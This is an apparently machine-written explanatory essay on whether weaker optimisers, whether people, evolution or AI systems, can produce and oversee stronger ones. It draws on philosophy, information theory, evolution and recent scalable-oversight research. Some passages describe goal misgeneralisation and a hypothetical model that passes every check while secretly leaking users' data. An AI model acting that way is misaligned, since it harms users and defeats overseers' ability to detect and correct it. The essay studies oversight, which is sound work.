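# Can a weaker optimiser reliably produce and oversee a stronger one?

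## What it means to be weaker, to produce and to oversee

An optimiser is a process that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some criterion. A chess program looking for a good move, a farmer who breeds from the best milkers in the herd, and natural selection are all optimisers. People argued about whether an optimiser can produce a more capable one long before there were computers. The question now has practical importance because AI companies use their current systems to build the next ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors without human involvement, as Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). AI already writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company reports cited in *Comprehension Audits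 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

If the successor is more capable than the people and programs that made it, somebody still has to judge its work. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Producing a stronger system and supervising it are different jobs, and most of the words used to discuss them ("weaker", "stronger", "oversee", even "optimiser") are less precise than they seem.

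### Optimisers

Definitions of an optimiser differ over how much has to happen inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser under this definition because its designer did the searching. No formal definition is generally accepted, according to *Defining optimization*, a page on a wiki about the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

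The looser sense of "optimiser" given at the start is adequate for comparing makers with the things they make. It excludes the bottle cap and includes natural selection, which has no internals that could represent an objective. It is also easier to apply, because anyone can record how well an AI system scores, while it is hard to tell from the system's behaviour whether it searches internally.

### Stronger at what, and with what

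One optimiser is stronger than another if it can reach higher scores on some range of tasks, given some amount of time, memory, knowledge and search. The comparison only makes sense for a specified range of tasks. Suppose two boxes each hold either a prize or nothing, and a searcher may open only one. There are four ways to fill the boxes. A searcher who always opens the left box finds a prize in two of the four, and so does a searcher who always opens the right box.

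The No Free Lunch theorems extend this to search in general. Averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, all search methods perform equally. A method that walks downhill to find a low point loses to a method that walks uphill on as many problems as it wins, once one weights each win by its size. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, traces the result to a simple sum:

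P(φ | A) = Σ P(φ | f, A) · P(f)

Here *f* runs over all problems, P(φ | f, A) is the probability that method *A* achieves the score φ on problem *f*, and P(f) is the probability of meeting that problem. The formula separates the method, described by the first factor, from the world, described by P(f). A method performs well to the extent that it suits the problems it is likely to meet.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) sets out the usual objection, that most of these possible problems are unnatural and would never arise in practice. That is fair, and it explains how engineers can have good reasons to prefer some methods to others. But Wolpert points out that knowing only that the real distribution of problems is uneven gives nobody a reason to choose one method over another, so one also has to say something about which problems come up.

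One might try to settle which optimiser is weaker by choosing a single, very broad set of tasks. The best-known attempt is by Legg and Hutter (2007), who define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts and receives observations in return. An agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Legg and Hutter recognise how much the choice of measure matters, and remark that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

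The choice of weights is the weak point. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any fixed behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some admissible weighting ranks it arbitrarily close to the top. Their construction gives enormous weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such weightings are unnatural, but they know of no agreed natural alternative. They also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every one of these environments and better in at least one. On a narrower range of tasks, one agent can easily do so, and "stronger" can then be defined without weights.

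Which of two optimisers is stronger can depend on how many trials they are allowed, as well as on the task. In *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?*, Ganguly and Menzies (2026) ran 20 optimisers on 106 software-engineering tasks, such as finding good settings for a database, and limited the number of settings each could try. No optimiser won outright, and on half the tasks the best optimiser with 30 trials was different from the best with 200.

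Memory can change an AI system's standing in the same way. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games. OpenAI reported that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% with the standard surrounding software and 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a condensed record of long sessions. OpenAI explained that the standard software had been discarding the oldest messages, which held what the model had seen and done earlier in the game. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, improved from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could carry its reasoning forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

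### Models and how they learn

A *model*, in machine learning, is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure, not a person, sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples and adjusting them in whichever direction improves the results. The *training signal* is the information that separates better results from worse ones, such as the right label for a photograph, the next word of a real text, or just a score.

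In *reinforcement learning* the signal is a score for what the model did, called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Legg and Hutter compare this to teaching an animal with food, and illustrate it with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, a player that learns from its winnings will switch to guessing 0 or 2. The person paying out only has to count the heads, and doesn't need to know about the bias.

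*Distillation* trains one model to reproduce quickly what a slower or larger process does. Suppose a model finds good answers by exploring a thousand lines of reasoning for each question. A second model, trained on the questions and final answers, may learn to give many of those answers immediately. It can then outperform the original when both have only a few seconds per question, yet be no better than the original with time for its full search. Here too, which model is stronger depends on the time allowed.

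### Ability and goals

Training shapes both what a system can do and what it pursues, and it can get one right and the other wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door during training happens to be red. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, it might go to the doors, or it might skilfully make its way to the red objects. In the second case, its ability to get through mazes has carried over to the new setting, but the goal its trainers intended has not.

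The two possible agents earn identical scores while all the doors are red, so testing on the training mazes cannot distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for. The standard example is natural selection, which favoured organisms that leave descendants but produced people who sometimes prefer not to have any. The opposite failure is a system that has the intended goal but lacks the ability to achieve it, as when a founder leaves a firm to an heir who shares all the founder's aims but may not know how to run it.

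### Producing, checking and overseeing

*Producing* a stronger optimiser means starting a process that results in one, whether or not the maker understands or controls it. *Checking* means deciding whether an output is correct or good. *Overseeing* means checking a system's work and using the verdicts to correct the system, so that it keeps behaving as intended. The overseer may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure.

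Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as factoring a number into primes shows. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will fail with 22 of them before reaching 83, which goes in 97 times. Someone who already has the answer only needs to multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that both are prime, for which there are quick tests. For a number with six hundred digits, trying each prime in turn could take longer than the sun will last, while a laptop could still multiply the factors in an instant.

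A thirty-year pension plan, which sets out how much to save each year and where to invest it, is hard to evaluate in advance. A careful reader can check the sums, the fees and the tax rules, but whether the plan is any good depends on returns, inflation, legislation and the saver's health over the next thirty years. Waiting helps only partly, because the saver ends up with a single outcome, and a foolish plan in a lucky market can beat a sensible one in a bad market. The saver could ask a second expert, but would then have to judge that expert.

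Suppose a woman who knows only school arithmetic trains one model to factor numbers and another to write pension plans. She rewards the factoring model whenever its factors multiply to the right number. If training succeeds, she has produced a model that factors far better than she does, and she can still check every answer it gives. She rewards the planning model whenever a plan looks sound to her. It may become a much better planner than she is, or only better at writing plans that look sound, and she can't tell which by reading the plans.

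So she may produce a stronger system and be unable to check its work. She might instead be able to check the work but not produce the system, since knowing how to multiply isn't enough to factor numbers, let alone to build a machine that does. Overseeing also takes more than checking. The factoring model might return correct factors every time but also send its customers' numbers to a stranger, and she wouldn't discover that by multiplying the factors. Or she might discover the leak and have no way to retrain the model. Overseeing a system doesn't require the skill to produce it, just as an inspector can enforce safety rules at a power station without being able to build one.

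*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. It separates the capacity to oversee from the oversight an organisation achieves, because a company with plenty of capacity may decide it isn't worth using. Bodkin and colleagues think something like this is happening at the leading AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the model did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve a result without understanding it, and they quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

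An overseer may fall short because it lacks skill or because it lacks time. Bodkin and colleagues cite one definition of scalable oversight as making good use of limited human attention, and another as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. They think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds expert understanding. A reviewer who could understand any single page of a program is still the weaker party if the pages arrive faster than anyone can read them. An overseer's weakness is therefore not fixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists proposed remedies that include giving the less capable overseer more computing power or having several highly capable systems debate one another, but warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

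### What "reliably" adds

Legg and Hutter observe that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually produce the desired result without much intelligence. A process that yields a stronger optimiser once in a billion tries does produce one, but not reliably. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a billion, a billion tries give a 63% chance and five billion give 99.3%. Repetition can therefore make an unreliable process reliable, but only if the maker can run enough tries and recognise a success when it occurs.

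A maker needs only one success that it can recognise and keep, but an overseer can fail by missing a single serious error, and that risk grows with the number of outputs it has to judge. An overseer that catches 99% of bad outputs will still miss about ten in every thousand, and one of those ten could be disastrous. We therefore need separate evidence on whether a weaker optimiser, with stated resources and on a stated range of tasks, can reliably make a stronger one, and on whether it can then keep judging the stronger one's work well enough to correct it.

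## The argument that a maker cannot exceed itself

Long before anyone built a machine that learns, philosophers argued that nothing can produce something more capable than itself. The argument has three premises:

1. Every ability that a made thing has must come from somewhere.
2. It can only come from the maker.
3. A maker cannot pass on more ability than it has.

The argument's conclusion is that nothing a maker produces can be more able than the maker. Taken literally, this is false, since a crane can lift more than its engineers can and a pocket calculator is better at long division than its designers. Defenders of the argument usually mean something narrower and harder to dismiss. They say a machine may be faster or stronger than its designer, but any judgement it shows is the designer's judgement, carried out at higher speed.

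### Descartes on causes

René Descartes gave the argument its best-known form in 1641. He wrote that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, because anything extra in the effect would have come from nothing. By "reality" he meant something like rank in the order of being. A stone has more of it than the stone's colour, and an infinite being has more than a finite one. He used the principle to argue that God exists, since he had the idea of an infinite being and thought a finite mind couldn't be the original source of that idea. He also applied it to machines. If someone has the idea of a very ingenious machine, the cause of that idea must really contain all the intricacy that the idea represents.

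A group of critics, whose objections Marin Mersenne collected, replied that sun, rain and earth are lifeless but produce flies and plants, which are alive. Descartes answered that animals lack reason and so have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks. He added that if they do have one, sun, rain and earth can't be their whole cause. This second answer protects the principle from any counterexample, because whenever an effect seems to exceed its cause, Descartes can reply that someone has left out part of the cause.

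But this defence undermines the argument's conclusion, because it makes the principle apply to *total* causes. A breeder is only part of the cause of a fast horse. The horse's ancestors, the mutations they carried, and the races that revealed which of them were fast are also part of the cause. If Descartes is right, the horse's speed comes from somewhere among these causes, but it needn't come from the breeder. His principle supports the premise that every ability has a source, but not the premise that the source is the maker.

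The same critics suggested that a mind could form the idea of a perfect being without help from one, by starting from its own modest degree of perfection and imagining further degrees added without end. Descartes agreed that the idea came from within him, but again traced its source back to his maker, holding that he could form the idea only because God had created him.

### Lovelace and Turing on instructions

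In the nineteenth century the argument moved from causes to instructions. Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The text of her note in *Ada Lovelace* (2012) makes clear that she meant this as a warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. In a longer extract in *The Analytical Engine*, she expects that arranging mathematics to suit the Engine will throw many subjects into "new lights", but she describes the Engine's own job as making available what people already knew.

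In one of several replies to Lovelace, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that the machines of her day could think for themselves, which doesn't show that they couldn't. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine, so if any such machine can originate something, the Engine could too.

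Some people restate Lovelace's point as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to credit him, not the machine, for the surprise. But he thought their view rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, we would gain nothing by working consequences out.

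Turing's most important reply was about teaching. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, and that sixty people programming at his own pace might take fifty years to fill it. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change to fix it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

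Lovelace's remark is ambiguous when applied to a machine that learns. Somebody had to know how to order the machine to learn, but nobody had to know how to order the things it eventually learned to do. The premise that makers can't pass on more than they have is true of step-by-step instructions, because someone who writes out a method for long division has to know one. It is false when a maker passes on a way of learning and the rest comes from elsewhere.

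### Ashby, Bigelow and the chess player

Chess was an obvious test because it seemed to need judgement. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, must have a person hidden inside it. But he also thought he could prove that no machine could play chess. Each step in a calculation follows from the one before, he wrote, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". Yudkowsky, in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, calls the remark amazingly sophisticated for its era and entirely wrong. A machine can play without calculating the course of the game in advance if it has a rule for choosing a move in any position.

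In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He excluded machines that win by calculating further ahead. If the designer can calculate only three moves ahead, the machine is limited to three as well, so it has to win by judging positions better.

Ashby discussed the question that year at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings where engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed control and communication in animals and machines. He proposed letting a random source vary how the chess machine plays and keeping the variations that led to better results. Random variation isn't limited to the designer's ideas, so the machine could find strategies the designer would never have suggested. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked on early computers, objected that noise adds no information. A stream of random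 numbers contains nothing about chess, so feeding one into the machine can't by itself improve its play.

Bigelow was right about the noise, but Ashby's machine also receives the results of its games. Suppose it judges positions using twenty yes-or-no settings, such as whether to prefer a bishop to a knight. There are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and the designer has no idea which is best. The machine can use random numbers to pick combinations to try, but information about which are good comes from playing games with them. Each win or loss can supply up to one bit of information, the amount learned from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one combination from a million takes at least twenty bits, and in practice many more than twenty games, because a good player sometimes loses.

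Turing had described the same limit two years earlier. He wrote that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So Turing wanted teachers to have other ways of communicating too. His limit applies to the information in the teacher's verdicts, not to the pupil's skill. In Ashby's scheme, the person giving the verdicts only needs to recognise checkmate, which a beginner can do. Arthur Samuel later wrote a checkers program that learned to play far better than he did.

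### What the information inequalities rule out

Information theory gives Bigelow's objection an exact form. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss two inequalities that appear to show that computation can't create anything new. One is the data processing inequality:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

*W* is a feature of the world that we are uncertain about, *X* is data that bear on it, and *Y* is anything a computer derives from *X*, with or without random numbers unconnected to *W*. I(X;W) is the mutual information between *X* and *W*, the average number of bits by which learning *X* reduces our uncertainty about *W*. The inequality means that processing data can't make them more informative about *W*.

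Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports how it landed. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A computer could translate the report or write a thousand pages of commentary on it, and the result would still carry at most 0.53 bits. A second witness, equally accurate and independent of the first, raises the total to 0.74 bits, because that witness also saw the coin.

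This does restrict makers. A model that only reworks the data it already has can't find out about events unrelated to those data. But the best move in a chess position differs from the coin because the rules of chess determine it. There is no uncertainty about the move in the sense that the inequality uses, even if nobody knows what it is, so the mutual information is zero both before and after any computation. The inequality holds, but it has no bearing on whether a program can become better at finding the move.

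The other inequality covers objects that involve no chance at all:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1)

Here *x* is a string of symbols and *f* is a procedure that turns it into another string, f(x). K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that carries out *f*, and O(1) is a fixed constant that depends on neither *x* nor *f*. The bound holds because the shortest programs for *x* and *f* can be joined, with a few extra bits, into a program that prints f(x). The shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than this one.

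If *x* is everything a maker knows and *f* is its method, then the product contains hardly more information than the maker and the method together. This doesn't show that a maker cannot exceed itself, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count how long a program takes to run. For example, a short program could print a table of the best move in every possible chess position by working backwards from the end of every possible game, although it would take an absurdly long time. The table's complexity is therefore little more than that of the rules. By this measure, a beginner who knows the rules and the method already has all the information in perfect chess, so the inequality doesn't rule out the beginner producing a stronger player, even a perfect one.

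The beginner lacks a program that finishes in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who knows how to solve chess with unlimited computing power might still be 47 years away from a solution that works with limited power. In the narrower version of the old argument, the designer already had everything the machine works out from its instructions, which is reasonable only if the designer has unlimited time.

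### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes computing time into account. Their motivating puzzle concerns AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess without learning from human games. The rules of chess and the program's learning method fit in a short description, yet the trained model takes up megabytes.

Suppose an observer wants to describe some data *X* as briefly as possible, using a program *P* that has to run within a time limit *T*. The description consists of the program, which captures patterns in the data, and whatever extra bits are needed to recover the exact data from those patterns. The observer chooses the program that minimises the total:

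|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data, and E is the average over the data that might turn up. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that this observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. An observer with more time may divide the same data differently.

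Computation can increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of *k* bits into a string of *n* bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from random bits. By the usual measure, the string contains no more than the *k* bits of the seed. But Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to fast programs, the string's entropy exceeds the seed's by almost *n* − *k* bits. Turing had something similar running on the Manchester computer by 1950, a small program that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one.

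Random-looking digits don't make anyone better at chess, so whether computation can increase structure matters more for a maker. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict well, and there was little structure to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly for as long as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. A maker's instructions can therefore be very short and still produce results that contain a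 great deal to learn, and their length is a poor guide to how much.

Another of their experiments bears on whether a product can have an ability that its source lacked. A simple program generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a table that gave, for each symbol, the probabilities of the next one. The model received each sequence and a copy of the table with the entries for some symbols missing. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing entries from the part of the sequence it had already seen. The model learned to do this, although the generating program never did it, since it had the whole table. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, in which the reader has to work out the culprit from the clues but the author may have chosen one before starting to write.

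How the data are arranged also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of chess games, with the final position written either before or after the moves. Models that saw the final position first had to work out how the game could have reached it. They absorbed more structure, and after further training they were considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

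Epiplexity isn't a measure of ability, as the puzzle result illustrates. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. Epiplexity can even fall as an observer becomes more powerful. With a small computing budget, the best way to predict rule 54 was to learn the many patterns it produces. Once the budget was large enough, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and its description was much shorter.

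The mathematics is also less complete than the experiments might suggest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues proved that epiplexity can grow without limit as data get longer, but their proof guarantees only very slow growth. They think there is probably no general limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they haven't proved it. This does little to support the old argument, which requires such a limit, because nobody has proved that one exists either.

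### No free lunch and "conservation of information"

The No Free Lunch theorems do not support the argument that a maker cannot exceed itself. They show that all search methods perform equally when averaged over every possible problem, so on that average no product searches better or worse than its maker. By the same reasoning, a chess grandmaster is no better at finding good moves than someone who picks them at random. The argument assumes that some makers and products are more able than others, but such differences appear only on the problems that actually come up. The theorems leave open how a method comes to suit those problems.

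William Dembski, a mathematician and prominent advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks tried to quantify this. Let *p* be the probability that a blind search succeeds and *q* the higher probability that some better search succeeds. Dembski and Marks call log₂(q/p) the *active information* in the better search. They then consider how hard it would be to find such a search by chance. Suppose searches succeed with probability *p* on average. At most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability *q* or more, since a larger fraction would raise the average above *p*. Someone who picks a search blindly therefore has at most a p/q chance of getting one that good, and multiplying p/q by *q* gives the original *p*. Dembski and Marks call this conservation of information. Dembski takes it as evidence that evolution could have succeeded only with information from an intelligent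 source.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves open where the information comes from. Suppose a thief has time for 30 attempts at a lock with three dials of ten digits each. Blind guessing, without repeats, opens it 3% of the time. If the lock is badly made and each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one by one and will always open it. This improvement amounts to about five bits of active information, which come from the lock, even though the thief knew none of the digits beforehand and the locksmith did not mean to reveal them.

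Dembski and Marks could answer that the thief's method only works on locks that click in the right places, and that most imaginable locks don't. That is true, but most imaginable locks never turn up, and neither do most of the problems in the No Free Lunch average. Where physical laws are stable, small changes often have small effects, so a searcher does well to try things similar to the best it has found so far. No Free Lunch doesn't explain why the world is so regular, but a weak maker can exploit the regularity without having created or understood it, much as the thief can use the clicks without knowing how the lock works.

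### The need for a criterion

None of these objections refutes the premise that every ability has a source. For a process that works by selection, the premise means something has to separate better candidates from worse ones. Random variation can't do this, and neither can computing power without a test to apply. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", and that criterion also needs a source.

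A selection criterion can be much simpler than the thing it selects. Turing gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic can test a candidate, and someone who counts up from 51 will reach the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. A person can set the problem without knowing the answer. Checkmate is a similar criterion on a larger scale. It takes only a few sentences to define, but people can spend a lifetime getting good at achieving it.

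The maker also doesn't have to invent the criterion. A horse breeder can rely on a stopwatch, and natural selection works without anyone choosing a criterion. But a maker that relies on selection can count on the product being more able than itself only by the criterion it applied. A breeder who selects for speed alone may get very fast horses with fragile legs. Breeding more horses wouldn't help a breeder who wanted strong legs but couldn't tell which horses had them.

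## Evolution: a simple process that made strong optimisers

Natural selection works like selective breeding, except that no breeder chooses which organisms reproduce. It requires only that organisms vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and small improvements accumulate over generations. The process has no foresight and no model of the world. A mutation's usefulness a thousand generations from now does not help it spread today, and nothing records why earlier variants failed.

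### How selection accumulates improvements

Selection makes evolution much faster than guessing whole genomes at random. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) considers a stretch of genome with *L* positions, each of which can hold any of *K* letters. If selection keeps each right letter once it appears, and only the wrong ones go on changing, it takes about K log L rounds to get them all right. People who doubt that evolution had enough time often imagine it guessing every letter at once, which would take about Kᴸ tries on average. With 1,000 positions and the four letters of DNA, K log L is about 28, while Kᴸ has 603 digits.

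The shortcut only works if each right letter helps by itself. Often the effect of one letter depends on others elsewhere in the genome, which biologists call epistasis. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard model with adjustable epistasis. Without any epistasis, the population always ends up with the best possible genome. If every position interacts with every other, a population whose genome has five million letters can expect only about 17 beneficial mutations before no single change would improve its genome, although much better genomes probably exist. Real organisms fall somewhere between these extremes, and selection would soon stop improving them if they were too close to the second.

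### How much information selection can add

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that a population can acquire at most about one bit of information per generation, if a generation is the time it takes to double. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he derived in 1995:

log₂(b/2) bits per generation

Here *b* is the average number of offspring per mating pair. In a stable population two of them survive to breed, and selecting two from *b* supplies log₂(b/2) bits, which is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. Worden measures information by how much selection narrows the range of visible traits, so a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. All traits share the same limited supply of bits, so a species that is evolving resistance to a disease has fewer left for evolving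 its brain.

Actual rates may be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. No individual would get all 40 bits right by luck, so he supposes the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and at a 2% advantage their descendants take about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation.

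The physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. Average fitness rises by about one bit per generation without sex, but can rise by on the order of √G bits with it. In a population with random genomes, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √G/2, and removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.4√G, or about 4,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genes, which restores most of the variation for the next generation. Without sex, the population soon consists of near-copies of its fittest members, and further gains depend on new mutations.

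Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a sum of separate contributions absurd. The way a protein folds isn't a sum of contributions from separate letters, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one step fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. But multiplication alone doesn't support Worden's limit, because MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank the offspring, and the ranking would be the same if each bad bit multiplied fitness by 0.99. The objection is stronger where parts are useful only in combination. Worden also says he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new variant. But sex can let several useful variants that arose in different individuals spread at the same time and combine in their descendants, whereas his ten stages happen one after another.

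A more general result explains why the estimates differ so much. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolution's outcomes from what they would be under mutation and chance alone. They proved that

information gained per generation ≤ k · N · C

where *N* is the size of the population, *C* measures how much fitness varies within it, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This allows gains up to *N* times faster than Kimura and Worden did, but only when selection on each position in the genome is weak. In one of their simulations, selection biased each of 1,000 positions by less than a tenth of a bit, and together these biases came to 88 bits.

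With a population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, the bound allows about 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore less efficient, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. Mammals also miscopy roughly one DNA letter in a hundred million per generation, and Yudkowsky stresses in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that most selection pressure goes into removing such errors, not promoting new mutations. He also treated one bit per generation as a firm limit for mammals, but that now looks too strict.

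### What the genome leaves to learning

By any of these estimates, selection is slow compared with the brains it produced. The human genome takes about 700 megabytes to write out. Selection opposes changes to at least 7% of it, and counting those letters gives 49 megabytes, about as much as the text in 80 books. Peck and Waxman warn against counting this way. In the model where everything interacts, selection opposes changes at all five million positions, although it determined only about 17 of the letters and the rest are random.

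A human brain has a little under 10¹¹ neurons, joined by something like 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse leads to would be more than half a million times as long as the genome. The genome therefore can't contain such a list, but this doesn't by itself prove that learning supplies the rest, since a short rule such as "connect each cell to its neighbours" can generate any number of connections. Genes can't, however, contain facts that differ from one childhood to the next. A baby born to Japanese parents and brought up in Lisbon will speak Portuguese, because it inherits a brain that can learn a language and learns the one spoken around it.

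Learning can also be far faster than selection. A person can learn to match 20,000 words to 20,000 meanings, which takes about 250,000 bits, in twenty years. At one bit per generation, selection would need about six million years to put that much information into the genome. Even at 600 bits per generation it would need ten thousand years, and vocabulary changes faster than that.

Worden uses his limit to argue, more boldly, that at most a few per cent of the human brain's design is new, since animal brains have evolved for more than 500 million years and the human brain has been expanding rapidly for only about two million. He infers that language must rely mainly on abilities other primates already had. The looser bound makes these conclusions less certain, though they would fit with the idea that selection mostly enlarged a learning system that already worked.

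### What the case proves

Evolution refutes the claim that a maker must be at least as capable as what it makes. It produced people, who are much stronger optimisers than natural selection on tasks that require planning for a situation nobody has met before. People landed on the Moon twelve years after launching the first satellite, while natural selection could hardly have produced a creature that flies there, because the intermediate stages wouldn't have left more offspring. Natural selection didn't have to be able to plan to produce people who can, just as a breeder doesn't have to be fast to breed a fast horse. The comparison should still cover a range of tasks, because evolution does better on some of them. Nobody can build a mosquito from scratch, and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs that took chemists years to develop.

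The process was simple, but it took an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. They calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. An engineer could need far less computation, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

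The case also doesn't show that selection produces intelligence *reliably*. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that small improvements might lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, so that most planets with life reach it, or that workable designs might be so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In either case, everyone who wonders how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so we would observe the same thing however rare success was.

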